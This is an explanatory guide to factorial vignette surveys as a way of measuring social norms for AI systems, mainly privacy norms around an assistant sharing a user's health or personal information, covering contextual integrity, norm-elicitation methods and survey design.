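# Using factorial vignette surveys to find out how AI systems should behave in different social contexts

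## What a factorial vignette survey is and why it is used to study norms for AI

In a factorial vignette survey, people judge short scenarios, or vignettes, whose details the researchers vary independently and at random. This lets them work out how much each detail shifts the judgement. Sociologists developed the method to study topics such as the social standing of households and the fairness of pay. Privacy researchers later adopted it, and several groups now use it to find out what people accept from mobile apps and AI systems.

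The method suits AI because the same act by an AI system can be right in one setting and wrong in another. Suppose an AI assistant with access to a woman's messages learns that she has started taking an antidepressant. Few people would object if it told her doctor, who is about to prescribe a second drug, but many would object if it told her manager. US law similarly bars a health care provider from giving a patient's information to an employer without her authorization, unless another law requires it, according to the federal health department (HHS). An employer may still ask the employee herself for a doctor's note if it needs one for sick leave, so it is sometimes proper for a manager to receive health information.

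An instruction to "respect privacy" does not settle such cases. An assistant that took it to mean "share nothing" would keep the prescription from the doctor, while one that took it to mean "share whatever the user has not forbidden" would tell the manager about the antidepressant. The instruction is useful only to someone who already knows which disclosures people regard as violations, and designers lack that knowledge.

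### Role, relationship and purpose

A role is the capacity in which someone acts, such as doctor, manager, tutor or personal assistant. A relationship is the tie between two parties, such as a doctor and a patient or two friends. The purpose of an act is what it is meant to achieve. A context is a particular combination of role, relationship and purpose, together with anything else that affects whether the act is acceptable.

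*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented exchange to show how much an AI's role matters. A user tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot apologises, declines to discuss his personal life and suggests that he look for help elsewhere. This reply would seem like a design fault in a mental health screener in a wellness app, but a maths tutor that gave it would seem to be staying within its role.

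Two people in the same relationship can also have different roles, as when a boss may give orders to an employee but not the other way around. AI adds a further complication because the company that provides the system shapes what passes between the user and the assistant. Anyone who asks about "the relationship" therefore has to specify whether they mean the user and the assistant, the user and the company, or the user and the person who receives the information.

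### From Rossi to Jasso

The method goes back to the American sociologist Peter Rossi's 1951 dissertation. According to the summary of a talk by the sociologist Guillermina Jasso at NYU Shanghai, Rossi's adviser, Paul Lazarsfeld, commented on the dissertation and suggested showing respondents vignettes about fictitious families with varying characteristics. Rossi joined this idea to the factorial experiment, in which researchers vary several factors at once and use every combination of their values. According to *Vignette Analysis* (Verneuer-Emre, Eifler and Dülmer, 2022), the combination is attractive because an experiment supports conclusions about causes and a survey helps to extend them to a wider population.

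The details that vary between vignettes are called factors, and the values each factor can take are its levels. The vignette universe is the set of all scenarios these levels can form. *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research* (Steiner, Atzmüller and Su, 2016) gives an example about fair pay in Austria. The vignettes described imaginary employees by gender (two levels) and by education, experience, industry and parental leave (three levels each). The universe therefore contained 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 162 employees, including a 29-year-old architect with five years' experience who had taken three months of leave. Each respondent judged only nine, because 162 would be too many for one person.

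Respondents in that study named an income, but in vignette surveys they more often rate each vignette on a scale. For *Putting mobile application privacy in context* (Martin and Shilton, 2016), a computer drew 40 vignettes at random for each respondent, who rated how well each one met their privacy expectations. In one vignette, a social networking app showed the user an advertisement based on the phone's contact list. The random draw made the factors uncorrelated, so no type of data, for instance, appeared mainly with one type of app.

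Jasso (2006), in *Factorial Survey Methods for Studying Beliefs and Judgments*, built Rossi's method into a general framework. It treats a person's judgements as the output of an equation that the researcher tries to recover. In a simple form, for one respondent, the equation is:

rating = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + e

Each x describes one detail of the vignette. For example, x₁ might be 1 if the recipient is a manager and 0 if the recipient is a doctor. The matching b is the number of points that detail adds or takes away for this respondent. The respondent's starting point is a, and e is what the listed details don't explain.

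Jasso's framework covers two kinds of equation. One describes beliefs about how the world works, such as what adolescents think makes a marriage happy. The other describes judgements of how things ought to be, such as whether a person's earnings are just. The framework also includes tests of whether different people have the same equation. These tests matter in a search for norms because an average can hide two groups who weigh the same detail in opposite ways.

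### Why random variation separates influences

A simple survey might have two factors with two levels each. An AI assistant shares a user's health information with either her doctor or her manager, and does so either to arrange sick leave or because the recipient is curious. Respondents rate the four vignettes from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 100 (completely acceptable), with the following invented averages.

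| Recipient | To arrange sick leave | Out of curiosity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 90 | 40 | 65 |
| Manager | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| Average | 80 | 25 | |

Replacing the doctor with the manager lowers the average rating by 25 points, and replacing sick leave with curiosity lowers it by 55. Changing the recipient lowers the rating by 30 points when the reason is curiosity but by only 20 when it is sick leave. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

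A pollster might instead ask only whether an AI assistant may share health information with the user's doctor, and then ask the same about her manager. Respondents then have to imagine the reason for sharing it. If nine in ten of them picture sick leave when they read "doctor", the average answer is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85. If only two in ten picture sick leave when they read "manager", the average is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 10 = 22. The pollster attributes the whole 63-point gap to the recipient, who accounts for only 20 to 30 points of it. The rest comes from the reasons respondents imagined. A designer who relied on the poll might stop the assistant from ever sending health information to a manager, even the sick note that the same respondents rate at 70.

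Random assignment removes the problem. Apart from chance differences, the doctor vignettes and the manager vignettes include the same mix of reasons, and strict and lenient respondents are equally likely to see either. Researchers can therefore no longer mistake a difference in the imagined reason for a difference between recipients.

The ambiguity of direct questions is a problem in privacy research. In *Measuring Privacy*, Martin and Nissenbaum (2016) repeated parts of two influential kinds of survey, one asking how "sensitive" people find different types of information and the other sorting people by their general concern about privacy. They then had 569 people rate vignettes that differed in who received the information and how it was used. The ratings of sensitive information depended heavily on both, and a person's general level of concern mattered relatively little.

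Vignettes can also make it harder for respondents to give the socially expected answer. To study whether Austrians think women should earn as much as men, Steiner and colleagues showed each respondent either only male or only female employees and compared the incomes that the two groups of respondents assigned. Most respondents would have endorsed equal pay if asked directly.

The separation works only for details that the researchers vary or state. If no vignette mentions whether the user asked the assistant to send the information, respondents will assume an answer, just as they assumed a reason in the poll. Steiner and colleagues also caution that the results do not automatically extend to other factors, other levels or other respondents.

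### What counts as a norm

Norms are a group's shared rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for various members in different situations (*The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020). These rules need not appear in any law or written code.

Behaviour alone is poor evidence of a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does whether or not they expect others to do it. A norm can also exist where nobody is visibly following it. The same entry cites a 1972 study of the Ik, a people facing starvation, who hunted alone to avoid sharing their catch. An observer would have seen no sharing, but hunting alone for this reason makes sense only if the hunters recognised a duty to share.

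Records of what people disclose to apps and chatbots have the same weakness when used as evidence. Someone may hand over data because refusing is inconvenient, but still think the company should not collect it. An AI system that learned its standards only from such records could mistake resignation for approval. This is the main reason to ask people for their judgements, although survey judgements have their own weaknesses.

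Sociologists have used factorial surveys to measure norms as well as opinions. Jasso and Opp (1997), in *Probing the Character of Norms*, studied norms of political action among people in Leipzig in 1993. They looked at whether each norm required or forbade an act, whether it held in all circumstances, how strongly people subscribed to it and how widely they shared it. More than two-thirds of the norms they measured were "bipolar", meaning they called for the act in some circumstances and forbade it in others. The norm for passing on health information seems to be of this type. Jasso and Opp also found that individuals disagreed about what the norms were, so a survey average may not describe a standard that the group shares.

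### Contextual integrity and its five parameters

Most existing surveys of norms for AI and data concern personal information, and most of these draw their factors from the theory of contextual integrity. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) tied the protection of privacy to the norms of specific contexts. Under this theory, sharing information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the social context it comes from. A patient who tells her doctor about her symptoms therefore keeps her privacy, even though her symptoms are no longer secret.

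Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by five parameters. Applied to the assistant, they look like this:

| Parameter | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who passes the information on | The AI assistant |
| Subject | Whom the information is about | The user |
| Recipient | Who receives it | Her doctor or her manager |
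| Information type | What kind of information it is | A prescription |
| Transmission principle | The condition on which it flows | In confidence, or with her consent |

Leaving out any of the five makes the description ambiguous. Changing one can also change what people expect of another. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016) gives the example of a patient who tells a doctor about a health problem in confidence. If she tells a friend instead, the governing principle may be reciprocity, since friends expect to hear about each other's troubles.

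The table has no separate row for purpose. In Nissenbaum's theory, purposes belong primarily to the context. Health care, for example, exists to relieve pain and cure disease, and its norms should serve those ends. A patient who fears that her employer will see her records may lie to her doctor or stay away, which defeats those ends. A particular disclosure also has its own, narrower purpose, and Nissenbaum has become increasingly inclined to add "use" as a further parameter.

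Studies that follow contextual integrity can handle purpose in different ways. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) made it a separate factor in their survey of ChatGPT users, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, whereas *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) treats it as part of the transmission principle when an AI agent has to judge a request. The theory also underlies tests of AI systems, including *Capable but Careless* (2026), which examines agents that operate a computer for a user.

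Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* allows for three results when an analyst compares an information flow with existing norms: the flow conforms, it breaches a norm, or no norm covers it. AI assistants probably produce many flows that no norm covers. Survey respondents will still rate vignettes about these flows, but their ratings may reflect opinions they formed on the spot. Norms also vary in detail, from the close regulation of conduct in a courtroom to the loose norms of a party, so even a survey with many vignettes cannot always find fine distinctions.

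A well-established norm may still be bad. Nissenbaum gives existing norms the benefit of the doubt because they may reflect a settled compromise between interests, but she accepts that some survive because they suit the powerful. She would therefore also judge a norm by how it affects people's interests, by ethical and political values, and by whether it serves the purposes of the context. Survey ratings can inform that judgment but can't replace it.

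### What a survey would have to show

A survey can establish reliable, fine-grained norms for AI conduct only if it measures the right judgement. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) asked 169 people whether they would "feel comfortable" with information being shared in various ways, sometimes through an AI assistant, and the *CIDER* (2026) dataset is based on the same question. But a person can be uncomfortable with a disclosure that she considers proper or believes most others would accept.

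To detect the contexts that matter, the survey also needs vignettes that include the details that change people's judgements, and enough answers to tell one combination of details from another. In the invented example, a single figure for "sharing with a manager" would be 40, which is far too low for sick leave and far too high for curiosity.

A norm belongs to a group, so the respondents must represent the group whose norm the AI is supposed to follow, and they must agree enough for the norm to count as shared. Their answers must also be stable. If the same people rate the same vignette very differently a few weeks later, small differences in ratings between contexts may be noise.

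Finally, the answers have to be valid outside the survey. A respondent who rates the sick-leave vignette at 70 may still object when her own AI assistant writes to her manager.

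## Choosing which judgement to ask for

The question below each vignette determines what the survey measures. A researcher can ask what respondents themselves find acceptable (personal approval) or what they believe most others find acceptable (the perceived norm). The researcher can also ask how comfortable respondents would feel in the situation, or whether they would support a rule about it.

The same person can give a different answer to each of these four questions. Suppose the AI assistant that knows about the woman's antidepressant tells her manager about it so that he can arrange her sick leave. The answers below are from an invented respondent, on a scale from 0 to 100.

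| Judgement | Wording | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Personal approval | How acceptable is it for the assistant to tell the manager? | 70 |
| Perceived norm | How acceptable would most people in your country find it? | 35 |
| Own comfort | How comfortable would you be if your assistant told your manager this about you? | 10 |
| Support for a rule | How strongly would you support a rule that lets AI assistants do this? | 20 |

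She approves because a manager who arranges leave needs some explanation. She thinks most people are stricter than she is about medical details at work. Her own manager gossips, so she would hate him to know. She opposes a general rule because she doubts that assistants can tell a genuine leave request from a pretext. Her answers are consistent, but a designer would probably let the assistant write to the manager after seeing only the 70, and would stop it after seeing only the 10.

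### Empirical and normative expectations

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes two kinds of belief that the phrase "what people expect" can refer to. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others do, such as "my colleagues gossip about sick leave". A normative expectation is a belief about what others think people should do, such as "my colleagues think it is wrong to gossip about sick leave".

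Bicchieri's definition of a social norm uses both empirical and normative expectations, as Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025) explain in *Experimental methods*, a review of ways to measure norms. A person must know that a rule exists and applies to the situation. She must also prefer to follow it if enough others follow it and enough others expect her to, sometimes with the threat of punishment. Some regularities need only the empirical expectation that others will follow them. A review of Bicchieri's *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of driving on the same side of the road as everyone else, which nobody is tempted to stop doing. People are often tempted to repeat what they were told in confidence, so a rule against it also needs normative expectations.

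The two kinds of expectation can conflict. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 people how onlookers would react to breaches of everyday norms and how they should react. Participants expected onlookers to gossip but did not think they should. A survey of norms therefore has to make clear that it is asking what most people find acceptable, not what most people do.

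Normative expectations can also differ from personal approval. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold one view but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite view. For example, 80 of 100 employees might accept an assistant that forwards their sick notes, while each of them believes that only 30 would. A survey of personal approval would accurately show that most employees accept the assistant, even though a survey of perceived norms would accurately show that most believe their colleagues would not.

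A two-step method that Bicchieri and Erte Xiao introduced in 2009 can reveal such a gap. Respondents first say whether a person should do something. They then guess how many others said yes, and earn money if they are right. They are not paid for honesty in the first step, so they may give the answer that makes them look good. Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2022) examined this possible weakness in *Measuring Norms*. Charness and colleagues report that tests found only a small, statistically non-significant effect. They also warn that the method can indicate a shared expectation where people in fact regard every option as neutral. That risk is probably greater for AI conduct that no existing norm covers.

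### Paying people to match the most common answer

The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber developed a one-step alternative in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2008). They described a situation to 115 people in Pittsburgh, who rated each possible action from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". At the end, the researchers picked one action at random and paid $5 to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common rating in the session.

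A participant therefore gained nothing by reporting a private opinion unless she thought others would report it too. People who must match each other's answers without talking tend to choose whatever stands out to all of them, and Krupka and Weber reasoned that a shared norm would stand out. They left a neutral option off the scale because it might have stood out for reasons unrelated to any norm.

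The situations were two versions of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide $10 with a stranger. In the standard version, she starts with the whole $10 and can give some away. In the "bully" version, each person starts with $5 and she can give or take. To end up with $8, she gives $2 in the standard version and takes $3 in the bully version. The most common rating was "somewhat inappropriate" for giving $2 and "very inappropriate" for taking $3, although both result in the same $8–$2 split.

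Krupka and Weber then used the ratings to predict behaviour. In their model, the value of an action *a* to the person who chooses it is:

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

Here π(a) is the money she ends up with, V is the value she places on money, N(a) is the measured appropriateness of the action, and γ is how much she cares about norms. Because participants rated taking as worse than giving, the model predicts that more people will choose an equal split in the bully version. A separate group of students played for real money. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 18% of them split the money equally in the standard version and 37% in the bully version.

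The method also requires researchers to specify whose norm they want to measure. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) had participants rate lateness and tipping, whose norms differ between countries. Some had to match the ratings of a person from their own university, and others those of a person chosen by place of birth. A survey about workplace assistants could likewise pay people for matching their co-workers' ratings.

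The method does not measure what respondents themselves approve of, so it cannot detect pluralistic ignorance. According to Charness and colleagues, it works best where a single norm dominates. It is also hard to understand, because the instructions ask people to answer truthfully from their own opinions but the payment rewards them for predicting other people's answers. *Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (Huffman, Kohno and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 751 Americans and added a comprehension question. About half of those assigned to the paid matching task misunderstood it at first.

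Huffman and colleagues confirmed that people judge taking more harshly than giving, but the matching task showed the smallest difference between the two. The difference was largest among people who gave their own view of how socially appropriate each action was, and their ratings also best predicted the choices in the original experiment. Fine-grained norms are harder to find with a measure that shrinks the differences between contexts.

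Payment made no detectable difference to the ratings. *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, which drew on more than 1,200 online participants, similarly found that unpaid questions about people's own and others' beliefs produced the same pattern as paid matching. That result holds where personal beliefs and social norms are well aligned, as they seem to be in the dictator game, but we can't assume they are for AI assistants. Huffman and colleagues also cite an experiment that added eye-catching labels to the matching task. The labels distorted the results only where there was no clear norm.

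Paying respondents for matching the most common rating is also difficult in a factorial vignette survey with many possible vignettes. If each respondent sees a random handful, only a few people may rate any given vignette, and the most common of four or five ratings depends largely on chance. Researchers who want to pay for matches therefore need a small set of vignettes that many people rate. Otherwise, they can ask "what would most people say?" without paying for matches, which is easy to do in a large survey.

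### How relationships shape moral judgements

A question about how a human teacher or manager should behave may not tell a designer how an AI system in the same role should behave. Psychologists have approached this problem by first measuring what people expect of human relationships. They distinguish four functions that a relationship can serve:

- Care means helping someone with basic needs without expecting a return.
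- Hierarchy means coordinating people who have unequal authority.
- Transaction, which earlier work calls reciprocity, means fair exchange between people of equal standing.
- Mating covers sexual and romantic partnership.

*How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments* (Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021), which established this approach, asked 423 Americans how far each of 20 relationships should serve each function. The scale ran from negative numbers, for functions the relationship should not serve, to positive numbers, for functions it should. A relationship's average ratings across the functions make up its profile.

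| Relationship | Care | Hierarchy | Reciprocity | Mating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boss and employee | 8 | 85 | 29 | −92 |
| Housemates | 25 | −4 | 87 | −52 |
| Romantic partners | 92 | −14 | 85 | 95 |

The researchers then chose 12 everyday acts that damage one of the four functions, such as walking away from someone who is crying. A new group of 1,320 people rated how wrong the acts were. Each person considered only one of ten relationships and heard nothing about the functions, so they could not simply have been keeping their ratings consistent with earlier answers.

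The first group's profiles predicted the second group's wrongness ratings. On their own, the profiles accounted for 30% of the variation, compared with 8% for ratings of how likely each act was in real life. A model that combined the two with a measure of how narrowly each act damaged a single function accounted for 63%. The likelihood ratings resemble Bicchieri's empirical expectations, so beliefs about what a relationship should involve explained more here than beliefs about what people do. Genetic relatedness, social closeness and interdependence did not significantly predict the wrongness ratings.

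The more two relationships' profiles differed, the more judgements about them tended to differ for mating, care and hierarchy, but not for reciprocity. *Author Correction* (Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2024) gives corrected correlations of 0.69 for mating, 0.50 for care, 0.29 for hierarchy and −0.10 for reciprocity. The researchers suspect that they had used "reciprocity" for two different things, keeping count of what each person owes the other, as business partners do, and responding to each other's needs, as friends do. A survey about AI companions that people pay for would have to distinguish the two.

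### Why the survey must vary the actor

AI profiles may differ from human ones for several reasons. On most accounts an AI system has no welfare needs, so people may think it should care for a user but that the user need not care for it. Even an AI "friend" could seem transactional because there is a company behind it. People may also refuse to give an AI authority that they would accept from a human.

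In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues tested this with 432 US adults. The survey covered seven relationships: coworkers, supervisor and assistant, teacher and student, mental health provider and patient, customer and seller, long-term romantic partners, and close friends. Some participants read about two humans and others about a human and an AI. Both groups rated how far each party should or should not behave in line with each of the four functions.

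Participants strongly endorsed care and romance in some human relationships, such as those between partners or close friends, but often resisted both when one party was an AI. They also wanted humans to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly all relationships. For example, they thought a human student should have the same authority as an AI teacher. A designer who copied the norms for human teachers would therefore give an AI teacher more authority than these participants wanted.

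Some norms carried over. Reinecke and colleagues compared the two sets of ratings with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The statistic was 0.08 for romantic behaviour between teacher and student, because people rejected this behaviour whether or not the teacher was an AI, and 0.15 for transaction between romantic partners. Neither difference was statistically significant. But no function or relationship matched completely, so a designer cannot sort roles by whether human norms apply.

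These results are hard to apply to present systems because the survey asked participants to imagine a superintelligent AI ten years ahead. A person might deny authority to a superintelligent teacher because she fears losing control to it, but not have that worry about a tutoring app that marks her homework. Her views on care could also differ between the two, in either direction. The survey gives good reason to vary the actor, but it doesn't show how large the difference between a human and a current AI assistant would be. A survey to measure that difference should describe the assistant as it is now, including what it can do without asking.

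The ratings also concern kinds of behaviour rather than particular acts. The researchers' wider 2025 proposal adds a stage in which new participants would judge specific acts by an AI, such as a companion teasing a user who says she is sad. This stage would test whether profiles for AI relationships predict moral judgements as well as the 2021 profiles did for human relationships. The researchers also recommend repeating the surveys over time and across cultures.

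### Whose standpoint the respondent takes

When an assistant passes on information, its user, the person the message is about, the recipient and a bystander with no stake may all judge the message differently. *It's My Agent, Not Me* compared the judgements of the first three in one experiment, which also compared human and AI senders.

The researchers took 60 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a collection of situations that breach privacy norms. In one, a person tells a mutual friend about a domestic violence survivor's new routine. For each scenario, a language model wrote nine versions of the message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. The least revealing version says that an unnamed friend is settling into a healthier routine. The most revealing version names Emily, the park where she jogs and the support group she attended, and mentions her first therapy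 session.

Each of the 169 US participants took one standpoint throughout and read either that a person was sending the messages or that the person's AI assistant was. They saw ten scenarios and answered yes or no to nine versions of each, which produced 1,650 sets of answers. In 72% of the sets, participants accepted some versions and rejected others, so a single question about whether the assistant may share the news would have missed these distinctions.

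The standpoint and the use of AI both changed which messages people accepted, but neither significantly changed overall acceptance. When a message was about a third person, acceptance fell as that person became more identifiable. It fell less steeply for recipients than for senders, while the people discussed did not differ from senders. When senders shared their own information, acceptance fell as the detail increased, again less steeply for recipients than for senders.

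An AI sender made participants more sensitive to identifying details, though not to detail in general. A further exploratory analysis found where acceptance changed significantly:

| Standpoint | Whose information | Version of the message | Change with an AI sender (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The sender's | Fully identifiable | −28 to −30 |
| Recipient | Someone else's | Fully identifiable | −13 to −15 |
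| Recipient | Someone else's | Not identifiable, moderately or very detailed | +14 to +16 |
| Sender | The sender's | Fully identifiable, general or moderately detailed | −24 |

The increases and decreases partly cancel out, which helps explain why the overall effect of AI was not significant. Reporting only that average would wrongly suggest that norms for human senders apply unchanged to AI senders.

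Participants in the AI groups read that the assistant "automatically" shared the information, a word that did not appear in the questions about human senders. Some of them may therefore have objected to a message that nobody had checked, rather than to the AI. A later survey could separate these explanations by varying whether the user approves the message first.

The standpoint may matter less when researchers ask for the perceived norm. In a paper also called *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) used paid matching with 114 students in Maastricht. Some had just played the dictator game, either as the person dividing the money or as the recipient, and others had not played. Ratings did not differ significantly between these groups. Erkut and colleagues contrast this with a study by Rustichini and Villeval, in which people reported their personal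 views of fairness before and after playing. Those who had acted against their earlier views tended to revise them to fit what they had done. The Maastricht result suggests that a bystander can report a shared norm about as well as the people involved, although a bystander cannot say what Emily would tolerate. The result may not extend to AI assistants, because the groups were small and the dictator game is simple.

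### Matching the question to its use

The perceived norm comes closest to the definition of a norm as a shared standard, and it seems less prone to self-serving answers. It is a poor choice where no standard exists yet. A wide spread of answers to the same vignette suggests this problem, since respondents describing one shared standard should roughly agree.

Questions about personal approval are easier to answer than questions about norms, and the answers may be more sensitive to context. They also suit new kinds of AI conduct, because people can have an opinion before they have any idea what others think. However, it is a mistake to report personal approval as a norm. One sign of this mistake is that when some respondents are asked what most others would say, their guesses differ from the measured approval. Another is that answers shift with the respondent's own stake in the vignette.

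Asking about participants' own comfort suits a designer setting up an assistant for one user. It is less suitable for finding a common standard, because comfort depends on the person. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, participants with a low need for privacy accepted about 25% of the fully identifiable messages about other people, compared with about 15% for those with a high need. Two participants with the same scenario, standpoint and type of sender gave the same answer to only 59% of the versions on average, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed coins. The CIDER dataset shares this limitation.

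A regulator or a company writing a policy needs to know how much people support a rule. But respondents asked about a rule have to think about every case it would cover, including abuses and mistakes, so their answers may reveal little about how they judge the case in the vignette. If support hardly changes when the purpose switches from sick leave to curiosity, respondents are probably judging AI assistants in general.

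If a survey describes only human actors, its ratings can be consistent and widely shared but still wrong for an AI. Researchers can detect this only if some vignettes have an AI as the actor. They can also randomise the wording of the question. If half the respondents rate their own approval and half rate what most people would say, the researchers can check whether replacing the doctor with the manager lowers both ratings by the same amount.

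## Writing the vignettes and deciding how many are needed

Suppose researchers want to know how an AI system should respond when someone asks it for its user's information. In their vignettes, they name the user Ruth and vary five factors.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| The AI's role | Personal assistant; workplace assistant provided by Ruth's employer; health coach; tutor |
| The asker's relationship to Ruth | Doctor; manager; coworker; partner; close friend |
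| Purpose | To help Ruth while she is ill; to check whether something she said is true; curiosity |
| Information type | The medicine she takes; her appointments this week; where she is now; how much money she has saved |
| Permission | Ruth has said the AI may share it; she has said nothing about it; she has asked the AI to keep it private |

The vignette universe contains 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 720 scenarios, all built from the same template. Here are two of them:

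> Ruth uses an AI system that her employer provides as a workplace assistant. The assistant knows which medicine she takes because she once mentioned it. Her manager asks the assistant for the name of the medicine so he can help Ruth while she is ill. Ruth has never said whether the assistant may share this. The assistant tells the manager.

> Ruth uses an AI system as a tutor for an evening course. The tutor knows how much money she has saved because she once mentioned it. A close friend asks the tutor how much she has saved, out of curiosity. Ruth has said that the tutor may share the amount. The tutor tells the friend.

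Respondents rate how acceptable it was for the AI to share the information, again from 0 to 100. Every vignette explains in the same words how the AI got the information, so respondents don't have to wonder whether it searched Ruth's messages.

### Choosing the factors

A first list of factors can come from theory. Ruth's factors all come from contextual integrity except purpose, which the researchers added. Permission serves as the transmission principle.

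Interviews show whether the list of factors matches how people think. Researchers can describe a bare request to a dozen people, such as "Ruth's manager asks her AI assistant about her medicine", and write down what each person wants to know before answering. If most of them ask whether Ruth agreed, permission belongs in the survey. Incident records, such as user complaints and news reports about AI systems disclosing information, can reveal details nobody thought of, such as the asker using someone else's account.

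A detail should become a factor only if there is reason to expect it to change the judgement. Auspurg, Hinz and Liebig (2009), in *Komplexität von Vignetten, Lerneffekte und Plausibilität im Faktoriellen Survey*, repeat Jasso's advice to base that expectation on theory, earlier studies or everyday observation. Each added factor multiplies the number of possible vignettes, and even one with two levels would double Ruth's universe to 1,440.

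Methodologists often recommend about seven factors, a rule of thumb based on how many pieces of information people can keep in mind at once. *The Past, Present and Future of Factorial Survey Experiments* (Treischl and Wolbring, 2022) reviewed 441 studies published between 1982 and 2018. Of these, 57% used close to seven factors, 38% used fewer and 5% used more.

### Removing impossible combinations

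None of Ruth's 720 vignettes is impossible, although some are odd, such as one in which a tutor knows how much she has saved. Some would become impossible if the researchers replaced "to help Ruth while she is ill" with "to prescribe a new drug". Only the doctor can prescribe, so they would have to remove the 192 vignettes in which someone else does, leaving 528.

The removal would create a correlation of about 0.52 between "doctor" and "to prescribe", which are uncorrelated in the full universe. The doctor's average rating would include a purpose that no other asker has, so it would no longer be comparable with the manager's. The researchers could still compare the two askers on the purposes they share, but with fewer ratings. It is often better to reword a level so that it fits everyone.

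Deciding which combinations are impossible is also hard. In a survey on fair pay, Auspurg and colleagues removed only logical contradictions, such as people with no work experience but many years at their firm. They kept rare cases because a survey limited to familiar combinations cannot show how people judge unfamiliar ones. This argument applies strongly to AI, since a combination that seems odd today may soon be common.

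### Drawing the vignettes

Nobody will rate all 720 vignettes, so the researchers must decide which ones each person sees. The simplest way is to draw 12 at random for each respondent. This works well over thousands of ratings, but a small draw can be unbalanced. If the whole survey used only 30 vignettes, most of the managers in them might happen to be curious.

An efficient design avoids relying on luck. A program searches for a selection in which the factors are as uncorrelated as possible and the levels of each factor appear about equally often. The usual measure of success is D-efficiency:

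D-efficiency = 100 × |X′X|^(1/p) / n

Here n is the number of vignettes and p is the number of quantities to estimate, including the starting point. X is a table with a row for each vignette and a column for each quantity. The determinant |X′X| grows as the columns vary more and overlap less. With suitable coding, a perfectly balanced and uncorrelated selection of vignettes scores 100, and researchers generally accept scores above 90.

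Efficient designs and full universes have become more common. According to Treischl and Wolbring, 71% of studies from 2000 to 2004 drew their vignettes at random, compared with 25% of those published after 2014. They also found that a growing number of studies did not report how they had selected their vignettes, so readers cannot check whether one factor's effect is mixed up with another's.

With 600 respondents rating 12 vignettes each, Ruth's researchers can use the whole vignette universe by dividing it into 60 sets of 12 and giving each set to 10 respondents.

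Showing every level equally often makes effects easier to estimate, but it gives rare requests the same weight as common ones. In the earlier example, the manager's average of 40 came from an equal mix of sick leave (70) and curiosity (10). If nine in ten real requests from managers were about sick leave, the average would be 64. Stantcheva's *Online Appendix for "How to Run Surveys"* describes a correction by de la Cuesta and colleagues, who weight each scenario by how often it occurs in the population of interest.

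### How a fraction can hide an interaction

An efficient design saves money by leaving out most of the universe, and what it leaves out can make two different effects look the same. Suppose the researchers go back to the earlier example, in which the recipient was a doctor or a manager and the purpose was sick leave or curiosity. They add permission as a third factor, which makes eight vignettes, but show only these four:

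| Recipient | Purpose | Permission | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Sick leave | Given | 90 |
| Doctor | Curiosity | Not given | 40 |
| Manager | Sick leave | Not given | 70 |
| Manager | Curiosity | Given | 10 |

The averages are the same as before because these invented respondents do not care about permission. The average rating is 50 with permission and 55 without it, so permission seems to make sharing less acceptable. This happens even though the selection looks flawless, with every level appearing twice, no two factors correlated, and a D-efficiency of 100.

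The 5-point gap comes from the interaction between recipient and purpose, since replacing the doctor with the manager lowers the rating by 10 points more for curiosity than for sick leave. The selected vignettes include permission only for the doctor with sick leave and the manager with curiosity. The estimated effect of permission therefore includes half of the 10-point interaction. Statisticians say that the two effects are confounded, or aliased.

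The error can also hide a real effect. If permission raised every rating by 5 points, the two effects would cancel out and permission would seem not to matter. Recruiting more people would not help, because they would rate the same four vignettes.

A design's "resolution" indicates which effects it keeps apart. Julia Kleinewiese, in the journal issue edited by Verneuer-Emre and colleagues, used a common program to find the smallest selections with a D-efficiency above 90. These are her results for a universe of 1,024 vignettes with six factors:

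| Resolution | What the design should keep apart | Smallest selection |
|---|---|---|
| III | Main effects from one another, but not from all two-factor interactions | 16 |
| IV | Main effects from one another and from all two-factor interactions, but not all of these interactions from one another | 64 or 128, depending on how many interactions she specified |
| V | All main effects and all two-factor interactions | 256 |

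The program's designs did not always meet their stated resolution. When Kleinewiese examined three resolution IV designs for a different vignette universe, some main effects were still confounded with interactions that she had not told the program to protect. She recommends resolution V where possible. Otherwise, researchers should check which effects are confounded and publish the list.

A Resolution III design is a poor choice for studying norms about information because it requires assuming that information type and recipient don't interact, and that interaction is much of what the survey is meant to find.

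### How many ratings are needed

Suppose that different people's ratings of the same vignette have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a measure of how widely they spread around their average. The 95% margin of error for an average of n ratings is then:

margin = 1.96 × 30 / √n

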